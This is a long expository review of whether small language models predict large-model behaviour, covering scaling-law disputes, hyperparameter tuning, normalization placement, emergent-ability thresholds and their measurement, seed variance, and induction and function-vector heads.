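The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in a parameter. The constant ε in the denominator of the update, usually 10^-8, is normally too small to matter. But gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and at the largest values tested they were about as small as ε. The denominator then stopped shrinking with the gradient, so the updates became too small. Lowering ε to 10^-15 improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3.

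These experiments cover training that diverges slowly. The team discussed but did not reproduce sudden jumps in loss, a separate problem from which runs often recover. The successful prediction also reached only one step up in model size. Still, a 4.8-billion-parameter run at the paper's default length of about 13 billion tokens takes only roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute for the 1-billion-parameter run in the earlier table. Researchers have similarly argued that outlier features, hidden dimensions with unusually large values, result from training settings.

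### Small models that were badly trained

The second reply also begins with training settings. A small model may mislead because somebody trained it badly, and the best-documented example is a disagreement over how to spend a compute budget. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes to find out how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise in 2022 and got a different answer. Both wrote the result in the same form:

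best number of parameters ∝ compute^a

Kaplan's team estimated the exponent a at 0.88, and Hoffmann's team estimated it at 0.5. Given 100 times as much compute, Kaplan's estimate implies training a model 58 times larger on slightly more text, while Hoffmann's implies training a model 10 times larger on 10 times as much text. OpenAI and others used Kaplan's estimate to choose the size of GPT-3 and several later models. By Hoffmann's estimate, those models had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.

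Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the difference with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. Using something close to Kaplan's setup, they got 0.84 on one of their two datasets. They then corrected the setup one step at a time:

- Kaplan's team had left out the compute used by the model's last layer. The omission understated the total by about 10% for larger models and 90% for the smallest. Including it brought a down to 0.71.
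- The warmup, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, was so long that small models could reach their best use of compute before it ended. Shortening it gave 0.60.
- Every model had used the same large batches of text for each update, so small models made only a few hundred updates. Choosing the batch size, learning rate and one AdamW setting separately for each model size gave 0.50.

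Hoffmann's team had suspected another setting, the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training. Adjusting that made little difference.

All three mistakes affected the smallest models most, which tilted the fitted line and made its predictions for large models wrong. Critics could fairly count this as a case of small models misleading people at great expense. But Porian and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's answer from models with fewer than a billion parameters, so small models were good enough for the question once they were trained properly.

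### How much tuning a small model needs

If settings are the problem, it matters how much work it takes to get them right. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, who work at Meta and New York University, set out to answer this with some of the smallest language models in the literature. They tried to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts pretraining loss from model size and the amount of training text:

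loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Researchers estimate all five constants from finished training runs.

The team fitted the law to models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to make decisions and kept models with 268 million for the final test. They adjusted these parameter counts slightly to track compute per token. At each size, they trained models with randomly chosen settings for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate and batch size, and fitted the law to the best results.

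With 4 random configurations at each size, the team saw no scaling law, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one reliably. With 64, a law was clear but extrapolated poorly. The team got an accurate law only with 256. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training greatly improved the law, though it was recognisable without this step.

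Small models need this many attempts because good settings are rare. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Bits per character is a form of loss that doesn't depend on how the model divides text into tokens. At these rates, four random attempts at the larger size have a 73% chance of including at least one good configuration, while the smaller size needs 16 attempts for the same chance. Even a configuration within 0.1 of the optimum can easily hide the trend, because the law's typical error at 268 million parameters was only about 0.004 bits per character after the full search.

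The paper explains mathematically how quickly a search improves. Near the best settings, the loss is shaped like a bowl. If k independent combinations of settings matter, the share of configurations within a height h of the bottom is proportional to h^(k/2). The best of M random attempts tends to be where that share is about 1/M, so its height above the bottom shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/k). The team estimated that k falls from about two in its smallest models to one in larger ones. By its calculation, which ignores random variation between runs, a search that takes 100 attempts when k is two takes about 14 when k is one and nearly 900 when k is three.

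An academic group has enough compute for a search like this. Because the team increased the training text in proportion to model size, compute grew with the square of the number of parameters, and one 1-billion-parameter run would have used as much as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters. All 256 runs at each of the four fitting sizes together use about a third as much compute as a single 1-billion-parameter run. The need for such a search casts doubt on much of the existing literature, though. If a paper compared two methods on a small model with a handful of learning rates, its result may reflect which method happened to be given better settings.

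Lourie and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters, while Wortsman's team found that larger models are more sensitive to the learning rate. Both may be right, because they measured different things. Wortsman's team averaged the excess loss over a fixed range of learning rates up to 0.3, so large models' failures at the top of the range greatly increased their measured sensitivity. It also trained every model on the same amount of text by default. Lourie's team counted how many random configurations ended up near the optimum, with learning rates no higher than 0.1 and more text for larger models. A large model could have more good settings and also fail more badly outside them. Researchers who use one of the several methods for carrying settings from a small model to a large one should therefore still look for the instabilities that Wortsman's team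 described.

### Pre-norm and post-norm

Lourie's team tried its approach on a question that took the field almost three years to settle. Each block of a transformer adds its output to its input, and a normalization layer rescales the values to keep training steady. The original design of 2017, post-norm, rescales after the addition. Pre-norm rescales the input to the block before the block processes it:

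post-norm: output = normalize(x + block(x))

pre-norm: output = x + block(normalize(x))

Researchers proposed pre-norm for stability in 2018. A 2019 study favoured it in most settings, but favoured post-norm for translation between languages with plenty of data. Researchers settled on pre-norm only in 2020, after a theoretical analysis of gradients at the start of training.

To see whether the answer could have been found with small models, the team trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. It tried 128 configurations of pre-norm at each size and, because post-norm was harder to tune, 511, 512 and 128 configurations of that design. By the 6-times rule, the comparison took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, including the extra runs with learning rate decay. That is close to the compute for the 1-billion-parameter run in the table, but the comparison would take longer than the figure suggests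 because very small models rarely use a GPU's full capacity.

Before comparing the designs, the team ran four checks. First, for both designs, the best results were distributed as they should be near an optimum, though for post-norm this held only among the very best runs. Second, tuning became markedly easier with size for pre-norm, while many post-norm runs still settled at a worse loss. Third, models with equal loss had similar accuracy on simple benchmarks, regardless of design. Finally, the team fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes, and these predicted results at the largest size very well for pre-norm and moderately well for post-norm.

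Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes tested. Whether it stays ahead at larger sizes depends on an assumption about E, the irreducible error. Post-norm eventually overtakes it, at sizes larger than any the team trained, if each design has its own E, but not if both share the same one. E matters so much because the other two terms in the formula shrink towards zero as models and datasets grow. Small models give little information about E, since their loss is still far above it. When the team fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes, the estimates of E varied widely.

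Lourie's team chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune, scaled better where the data were reliable, and kept its lead if both designs approach the same final loss. This was sensible, but the team already knew which design the field had adopted. A researcher in 2018 would have had two fits that predicted the 134-million-parameter results about equally well but gave different predictions for much larger models. The experiments would have justified preferring pre-norm, but with much less certainty at the scale where people wanted to use it. Even the 268-million-parameter models in the main experiment used only about one 36-millionth of the training compute estimated for Grok 4.

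### Equal loss and equal capability

Comparing designs by their loss makes sense only if loss is a guide to what models can do. Lourie's team assumes that two models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters or architecture. This assumption comes mainly from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on other datasets and tasks. The study found that the pretraining data determined this relationship. Changing the model size, the hyperparameters or the way text is split into tokens generally had little effect on it, as did replacing a Llama-style transformer with Mamba, a different type of network.

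The assumption lets a researcher choose the better of two designs without forecasting their specific abilities. Such forecasts are hard to make, because Lourie's earlier work found that as few as 39% of benchmark tasks improve predictably with scale. But if one design reaches every level of loss with less compute, it also reaches every associated ability with less compute, whatever those abilities are.

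If a model's abilities depend on its loss rather than its size, a small model that lacks an ability may only need more training. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version mostly failed at three-digit addition, and on this view it failed because its loss was too high. A smaller model trained to the loss of the full GPT-3 on the same text should be able to add. Some researchers report that abilities do appear at a particular loss whatever the model's size. But under the scaling law, even unlimited text cannot bring the loss of a model with a fixed number of parameters below E + A / parameters^α. A small enough model will never reach the loss at which some abilities appear, so size matters even if abilities depend directly on loss.

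The evidence is also narrower than the assumption. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that factors other than data "generally have limited impact", which leaves room for exceptions. Lourie's team tested the assumption on multiple-choice benchmarks, and to compare designs they needed tasks easy enough for tiny models to beat guessing. These tests cover simple abilities, while the debate about scale is mostly about difficult ones. Two models can also get equal scores by different internal methods, so the assumption doesn't rule out changed effects.

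The requirement to keep the data fixed rules out research that compares training datasets. Equal loss can't be treated as equal capability in these comparisons, because changing the data changes the relationship between loss and capability. Lourie's team accepts this and limits its method to experiments that change the model. The team says small models currently have limited power to predict large-scale results for experiments on data.

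### The same stages and the same circuits

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tests directly whether small and large models learn in the same way. It compares the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters with n-gram probabilities, which are estimates based on how often a word follows the previous few words in the training text. A 1-gram probability is the word's overall frequency, a 2-gram probability takes account of one preceding word, and so on.

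Early in training, the models' predictions most closely matched word frequencies, and later they matched 2-grams, then longer sequences up to 5-grams, the longest the team measured. Transformers of all sizes followed this order, and so did two other types of network at the one size tested. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words. However, larger models moved further away from the short n-grams as training went on.

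This is good evidence that small models are a fair guide to how learning generally proceeds. It is weaker evidence about specific abilities, because the measure averages over words in ordinary sentences. Two models could match almost perfectly on that measure even if only one could add three-digit numbers, since very few words in ordinary text depend on that ability.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had earlier searched Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for circuits, the small sets of components and connections that a model uses for a particular task. One of their four tasks was the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. To test a proposed circuit, they ran the model on that sentence but replaced the values on connections outside the circuit with values from a version in which Mary gives the drink.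 If the model still predicted "Mary", the circuit was enough to produce the answer. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Tigges and colleagues found, as Trott did, that attention heads develop at similar times in models of different sizes, but they studied larger models and more complex heads. The heads that copy the correct name into the answer appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size. Individual heads sometimes changed function during training, but the overall method stayed the same and tended to be similar in small and large models. Larger models used more components to carry it out.

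These results partly answer the warning in *MIB* that GPT-2 Small may solve such tasks differently from larger models. They also include a difference that seems unrelated to scale. Certain heads that reduce the probability of repeated words hurt performance on this task in GPT-2 Small but helped in Pythia. A researcher who compared GPT-2 Small with one large Pythia model could easily mistake this difference for an effect of size.

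The team deliberately chose tasks that even its smaller models could do, and all but the weakest Pythia model ended up performing them about equally well. That was the right choice for detecting changed effects, because researchers can compare a circuit only between models that both perform the task. But it also means the study could not have found a missing effect.

### An earlier gap in scale

Universities have fallen behind industry in this field before. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) compares the present with 2005, when Franz Och of Google presented a translation system whose language model had trained on more than a trillion words. The system's accuracy rose steadily with the amount of text. One of the paper's authors was there and recalls PhD students wondering whether their dissertations still mattered.

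Commercial systems then dominated translation into English for years. In 2013, an academic group with modest hardware won the main public competition, largely because of KenLM, a software library that greatly reduced the computing resources needed to build and run very large word-sequence models. Saphra and colleagues conclude that gaps in scale are temporary. They add that small laboratories can help close them, because a more efficient algorithm developed on cheap hardware usually stays more efficient on expensive hardware.

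The same history includes an effect that clearly vanished at scale. Academics in that period often improved systems trained on little text by adding information about grammar. Google tested the promising methods at industrial scale, but none produced a lasting improvement, and its system remained phrase-based to the end. Saphra's team concedes that hopes for these methods may have rested on "unfounded optimism". A large body of text apparently already contained much of the information that the grammatical rules supplied. The contrast with KenLM suggests, as a rough guide, that savings in time or memory are more likely to persist at scale than gains from methods that make up for a shortage of data.

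Closing that gap also took eight years. The paper uses the Moore's law figure that processing power doubles about every two years, which gives a 16-fold increase over eight years. The training compute of notable models has recently doubled every five months, and at that rate it would grow roughly 600,000-fold in eight years. Academics can expect to catch up with today's models eventually, as they did with BERT, but companies will probably have moved much further ahead by then.

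### Behaviours no one has seen in a small model

Wortsman's team knew what to look for because engineers had already watched large runs fail, identified the quantity that grew out of control and found a remedy. The team then found the conditions under which small models fail in the same way. This method works well for studying a known effect with less compute. Researchers have no such starting point when a behaviour has appeared only in large models and nobody knows its cause, and they don't even have a description of a behaviour that hasn't appeared anywhere.

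The problem with AdamW's ε comes closest to an exception. The team found it by tracking gradients in small models as they shrank towards the size of ε, where trouble was likely. They could recognise that threshold because ε appears in the update formula, so anyone can work out what happens when gradients become that small. Most abilities, and most of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, have no comparable formula. A researcher could measure hundreds of trends inside small models without knowing which one to watch or what level would matter.

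Failure to find a behaviour in small models is also hard to interpret. Before 2023, a researcher who trained small models at ordinary learning rates would have seen no runaway attention logits and could reasonably have called them a large-model effect. Other behaviours on the critics' list may also appear in small models under the right settings. But if defenders say this about every missing effect, no experiment can prove them wrong, because there are always more settings to try. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies which small model should show the behaviour, under what conditions, and how to measure it.

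Finally, all the training experiments and model comparisons in the studies above concern pretraining. Commercial models then go through further stages, including reinforcement learning, which can change their behaviour considerably. None of these studies tested whether two models with the same pretraining loss respond differently to that later training. The models might, particularly if only one can already do the task well enough to earn a reward.

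## Are the thresholds real or made by measurement?

Critics of small-model research rely heavily on abilities that appear only above a certain scale. If those thresholds are real, a laboratory limited to smaller models can't study these abilities. But if a jump comes from the way researchers score the answers, small models already have a weak form of the ability that a better test would reveal.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. In many of their cases, the prompt includes a few worked examples of the task. Scores stay near random guessing over a wide range of training compute, then rise well above it.

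One of their curves covers adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached 2 × 10^22 FLOP, at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose at 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Another curve covers MMLU, the 57-subject exam. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better. Even 10^22 FLOP is more than five times the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run in the earlier table, so a university group training its own models in those years would have seen MMLU scores no better than guessing.

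OpenAI's researchers misread one of these flat curves. Given one example, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They suggested the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed building a model of similar size with a different design. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without that redesign, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

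Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability emerges is "not an immutable property of the ability", because better data or training could lower it. For example, on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, but a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and less training compute did better. Wei and colleagues could only guess why, since testing every difference between the models would have cost too much.

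### All-or-nothing scores

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose the answer to a sum takes five tokens, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring counts an answer only if every token is right, so the expected accuracy is p^5. Here p = e^(−loss), where loss is the model's loss on the correct token, which usually falls smoothly with scale. The table shows four models on a test of 200 sums.

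| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 3.5 | 0.2% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 33% | 66 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% | 155 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while exact-match accuracy barely moves and then rises sharply. The weakest model has about a 61% chance of scoring zero on the whole test. At the usual 95% confidence level, a score of 0 out of 200 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 1.5%, which a model reaches when it gets about 43% of tokens right. A researcher who records that score therefore can't tell whether the model has some ability at the task or none.

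Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even without long answers. If the probability a model gives the correct answer rises gradually from 0.45 to 0.55 on every two-option question, its score goes from 0 to 100%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether measurement creates the thresholds, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on the four GPT-3 models then on sale. Exact-match accuracy jumped when answers had four or five digits, but when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test items and found that even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, answered more problems exactly right than chance would predict. In BIG-Bench, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities, though how much this proves depends on how many of the tasks use those metrics. They also produced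 jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them with strict metrics.

The arithmetic behind this argument is sound, but the evidence from GPT-3 is weaker than it looks. The two largest models had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and four points with a 26-fold gap between the last two can't show that a curve is smooth. Partial credit can also reward something other than the ability being tested. When two four-digit numbers add up to a five-digit one, the first digit is always 1. If each token is one digit, a model that has learned only this and guesses the rest gets about 28% of the tokens right, close to the weakest model in the table, without doing any addition. The result with extra test items is better evidence, because exact match gives no credit for getting only some of the digits right.

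The two papers also use different definitions. Wei and colleagues don't mention suddenness in their formal definition, although they assume it in their discussion, while Schaeffer's team attacked the claim that abilities appear sharply and unpredictably. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that an ability that grows gradually is still present in large models and absent in small ones. Wei's team had warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved in small models even though their scores stayed near chance.

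In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer concluded of artificial general intelligence that "we should be able to see it coming". That doesn't follow from the experiments. As CSET points out, researchers devised the smooth metrics after they had seen the jumps, and finding such a metric in advance for a complicated task is much harder than counting wrong digits.

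### A threshold in loss

Scoring does not explain every threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found some that remained under better metrics. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Scores on eight tests improved from the start, but scores on the other four stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

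Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters followed the same curve when the team plotted scores against loss. This is further support for the assumption that equal loss means equal capability, at least when the training text is fixed. It also shows how a threshold in loss can look like one in size. If the amount of text is fixed, the scaling law from the previous section gives

smallest model with the ability = (A / (threshold − floor))^(1/α)

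where the floor is the loss that an unlimited number of parameters would reach on that text. More text lowers the floor, so a smaller model can cross the threshold. If the floor lies above the threshold, no model is big enough. The same question arises when researchers report a threshold in a model's internal values, such as the change in outlier features at 6.7 billion parameters.

Du and colleagues also tried two smoother metrics on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability that models gave to the correct option stayed flat until they reached the same loss. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better, improved before the threshold, as Schaeffer's argument predicts. But that improvement had nothing to do with knowing answers. On four-option questions with the correct letter evenly distributed, a model can lower its average Brier score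 from 1.5 to 0.75 without using the question at all, by switching from always giving A 100% to always giving each option 25%. Only a score below 0.75 shows any knowledge, and models got there only after crossing the threshold.

This reply is strong for multiple-choice exams but weaker for the maths problems. The team reported only exact-match results for those problems, so some of that threshold may still come from the scoring. The exam threshold might also partly reflect models learning to answer with a letter, but that can't fully explain it, because models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

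The loss threshold is bad news for a small laboratory. Du's team also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed near chance on the four hard tests. The largest of these runs took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, five times the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run. A small laboratory could in principle train for longer, but Du's team trained its 1.5-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, which would take four A100s about 630 days at 40% of their rated speed.

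### Lucky and unlucky runs

Most scaling curves rest on one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. In one experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed, with few in between.

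As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size could therefore see a sudden jump or a steady rise depending on luck. Zhao and colleagues also found a real minimum size. No single-layer model succeeded, however wide. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers when they varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width, though most runs at those sizes still failed.

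The models still fell into two groups when the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in each answer. So the two groups had learned different things, and the split wasn't an artifact of exact match. The abrupt change in a typical run was partly due to chance.

Evidence from larger models is less direct. Training Qwen2.5 models repeatedly from scratch would have taken too much compute, so the team took finished models, randomized the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group near 0% accuracy and a group at 25% or above, while models with 1.5 billion all reached about 25% or more. Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, and the models near 0% fell below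 that because they didn't produce valid answers. The split is therefore mainly between models that relearned the answer format and models that did not. The experiment can't show how much results vary between full pretraining runs, because each model kept most of its original parameters.

If the pattern does hold more widely, a single failed run is weak evidence about what models of that size can learn. If an ability appears in one run out of ten, researchers need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. That many runs is easy with toy models like the ones that learned addition, each of which took at most six hours on one GPU. Doing the 1-billion-parameter run 22 times would take four A100s more than two and a half years.

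### Forecasting a threshold from below

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict a threshold from models that had not reached it. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of the task, and found that the ability then appeared at a higher loss, in weaker models. More examples moved the threshold further. They described this with two formulas:

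score = baseline + slope × max(threshold − loss, 0)

threshold = C + k × (log of the number of examples)^a

In the first formula, the score stays flat until loss falls below the threshold. The second describes how fine-tuning moves that threshold. The team estimated the constants by fine-tuning models on different amounts of data. They then set the amount of data to the handful of examples that a prompt would contain, to predict the threshold for models without fine-tuning.

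They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open-weight models, using only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version to predict when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions would improve. On all four tests, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They also found that MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, still had thresholds when scored with a continuous metric, consistent with Du's results.

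The method worked only over short ranges, up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though it used stronger models than the earliest successful forecast. In a bolder attempt, the team predicted that Llama 2, which solved 0.16% of a set of hard programming problems at 70 billion parameters, would start to improve at around 325 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 of that size, so nobody can check the prediction. Forecasting four times ahead covers very little of the gap between the 1-billion-parameter run and Grok 4.

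Even when a threshold is correctly placed, performance may not follow an orderly trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. The other 28 included sudden breakthroughs, but also tasks with noisy scores, no trend, or scores that got worse, so the remaining 61% can't all be counted as emergent abilities. All 46 tasks come from one study, so the percentage may not apply to others.

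For small laboratories, the most relevant example in Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Models from 20 million to 1 billion parameters showed no trend on it, but another study's models, which covered a wider range of loss, showed one. A flat line may only mean that the models were too similar in loss. Lourie and colleagues conclude that careful choice of metrics reduces such irregularities but doesn't eliminate them.

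### Thresholds that have fallen

Some thresholds from the 2022 survey have since fallen substantially. The smallest GPT-3 model to beat guessing on MMLU had 175 billion parameters and was trained with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. In Snell's experiments, OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters both beat guessing by the end of training, and the earliest checkpoint to do so had used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The threshold therefore fell by a factor of 25 in parameters and about six in training compute.

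The best-known case is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. According to Wei and colleagues, it beat ordinary prompting on maths word problems only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP, or around 100 billion parameters. Anyone working with smaller models would have concluded that it didn't help. Developers have since taught much smaller models to reason step by step by training them on solutions written by larger ones, a process called distillation.

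The 2022 survey already contained a hint that this was possible, and it also described an experiment in which Google researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the steps of eight-digit additions. Writing out the steps helped models with as few as 40 million parameters, trained with about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, or one-twentieth of the compute used for the 1-billion-parameter run. The high threshold applied to models that learned only from a few examples in the prompt. Models about 1,700 times smaller could use the steps after being trained on them, at least for addition.

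Du's results are consistent with a fall but don't measure it. The models wrote out intermediate steps on GSM8K and began to succeed at the same loss whatever their size. But the team didn't compare these results with those from asking for the answer directly, so they don't show where writing out the steps starts to help.

Falling thresholds help academics less than they might seem to. Distillation needs a larger model to write the solutions, and researchers must first know that the ability is worth teaching. Wortsman's team similarly had to know which training failures to look for.

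### Options for a small laboratory

If a group's 1-billion-parameter model scores zero on a task that large models do well, the check that takes the least compute is to run many more test items and record the probability of each correct token. The group also needs to work out what a model that ignored the question would score, as Du's team did for the Brier score. If the probabilities beat that baseline and rise with model size, the group can study how the ability develops. But it can't assume that a model that is right 3% of the time uses the same method as one that is right 80% of the time.

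After that, fine-tuning requires the fewest resources. A few hundred examples may be enough, and the checkpoints are free to download. But the resulting model has been taught to do the task, and Snell's team couldn't determine whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up its development. This may not matter for research on whether a small model can have an ability, but it matters a great deal for research on whether the ability arises without anybody intending it, which is often what safety researchers want to know.

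Running more seeds makes sense when the models are tiny or when existing runs already give different results. Otherwise it is probably the worst use of a small compute budget, since each new seed requires another full run.

If none of this works, the models the group can train are too small to show the effect, and it should switch to larger open-weight models, which it can inspect but not retrain. For MMLU, each training run would need about 5 × 10^22 FLOP to reach the threshold that Snell's team observed. That would take more than three years on four A100s, and a comparison needs at least two runs.

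## Does in-context learning work differently in large models?

In-context learning is the most closely studied candidate for a changed effect, one that small and large models share but may produce in different ways. Tigges and colleagues found similar circuits in models of different sizes for the sentence about Mary and John, but that sentence contains no examples to learn from. Researchers have three main accounts of what models do with examples in a prompt, and they first worked out two of them on very small transformers.

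### Induction heads

An attention layer contains many heads, units that each calculate their own attention weights and so draw information from different earlier tokens. Suppose a prompt reads "fig 2 plum 7 oak 4 plum". The obvious continuation is 7, and two heads in different layers can produce it:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the token just before. The position that holds 7 now also carries a record of "plum".
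2. At the final "plum", a head in a later layer looks for positions that carry a record of "plum". It finds the 7, copies it, and makes 7 more likely as the next token.

The second of these is an induction head. The heads that Trott tracked in Pythia do the first step. The procedure works with any tokens, so it can continue any repeated sequence, even a random one.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads do most of the in-context learning in transformers of every size. The team, at Anthropic, used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones. Their measure, which later work renamed and turned round so that higher is better, was

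token-loss difference = loss on the 50th token − loss on the 500th token

averaged over many texts. They followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

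One-layer models never improved much, as the theory predicts, because an induction head needs another head in an earlier layer. When the team changed the architecture so that a single head could also use the preceding token, one-layer models improved too. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the in-context learning.

The team had no such removal experiments for its full-scale models. It rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "strong, causal" for small attention-only models but "medium, correlational" for large ones, and wrote that "the larger the models get, the harder it is to establish". It did find suggestive examples in its 13-billion-parameter model. One head that copied random sequences also matched words across English, French and German, and another matched lines by category, such as a month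 followed by an animal. But the paper also noted that extrapolating from small models could fail, because larger models have more heads and so more room for other mechanisms that form at the same time.

### Function-vector heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found some of that other machinery. If a prompt lists words with their opposites, a few heads turn out to carry a compact representation of the task itself, "give the opposite". The team found these heads as follows:

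1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything and the model usually fails.
3. Run a shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Do this for every head, and average the rise over many tasks.

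The heads with the largest rise are function-vector heads. Researchers add these heads' average outputs together to get a function vector, a list of numbers they can insert into the model while it processes another prompt. If the vector for opposites encodes the task, the model should then produce opposites.

It mostly did. The table gives average accuracy on six simple tasks, including opposites, capital cities and English-to-French translation.

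| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added | No examples | No examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because the team counted only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. The effect is clearly present at 70 billion parameters, and about 2% of the heads in each model were enough to produce it. It is less clear whether the effect grows with size. GPT-NeoX has three times as many parameters as GPT-J but did no better, and Llama 2 differs from both in more than size, since it was trained on more than four times as much text as either.

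Inserting a vector shows that these heads carry enough information to trigger a task, but not that the model depends on them when it processes a normal prompt, or that induction heads matter less. Testing those claims required removing both kinds of head from the same models.

### Removing both kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, did so in 12 open-weight models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. (Steinhardt also wrote the posts on emergence.) They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and another 19 to measure few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few examples (here, ten).

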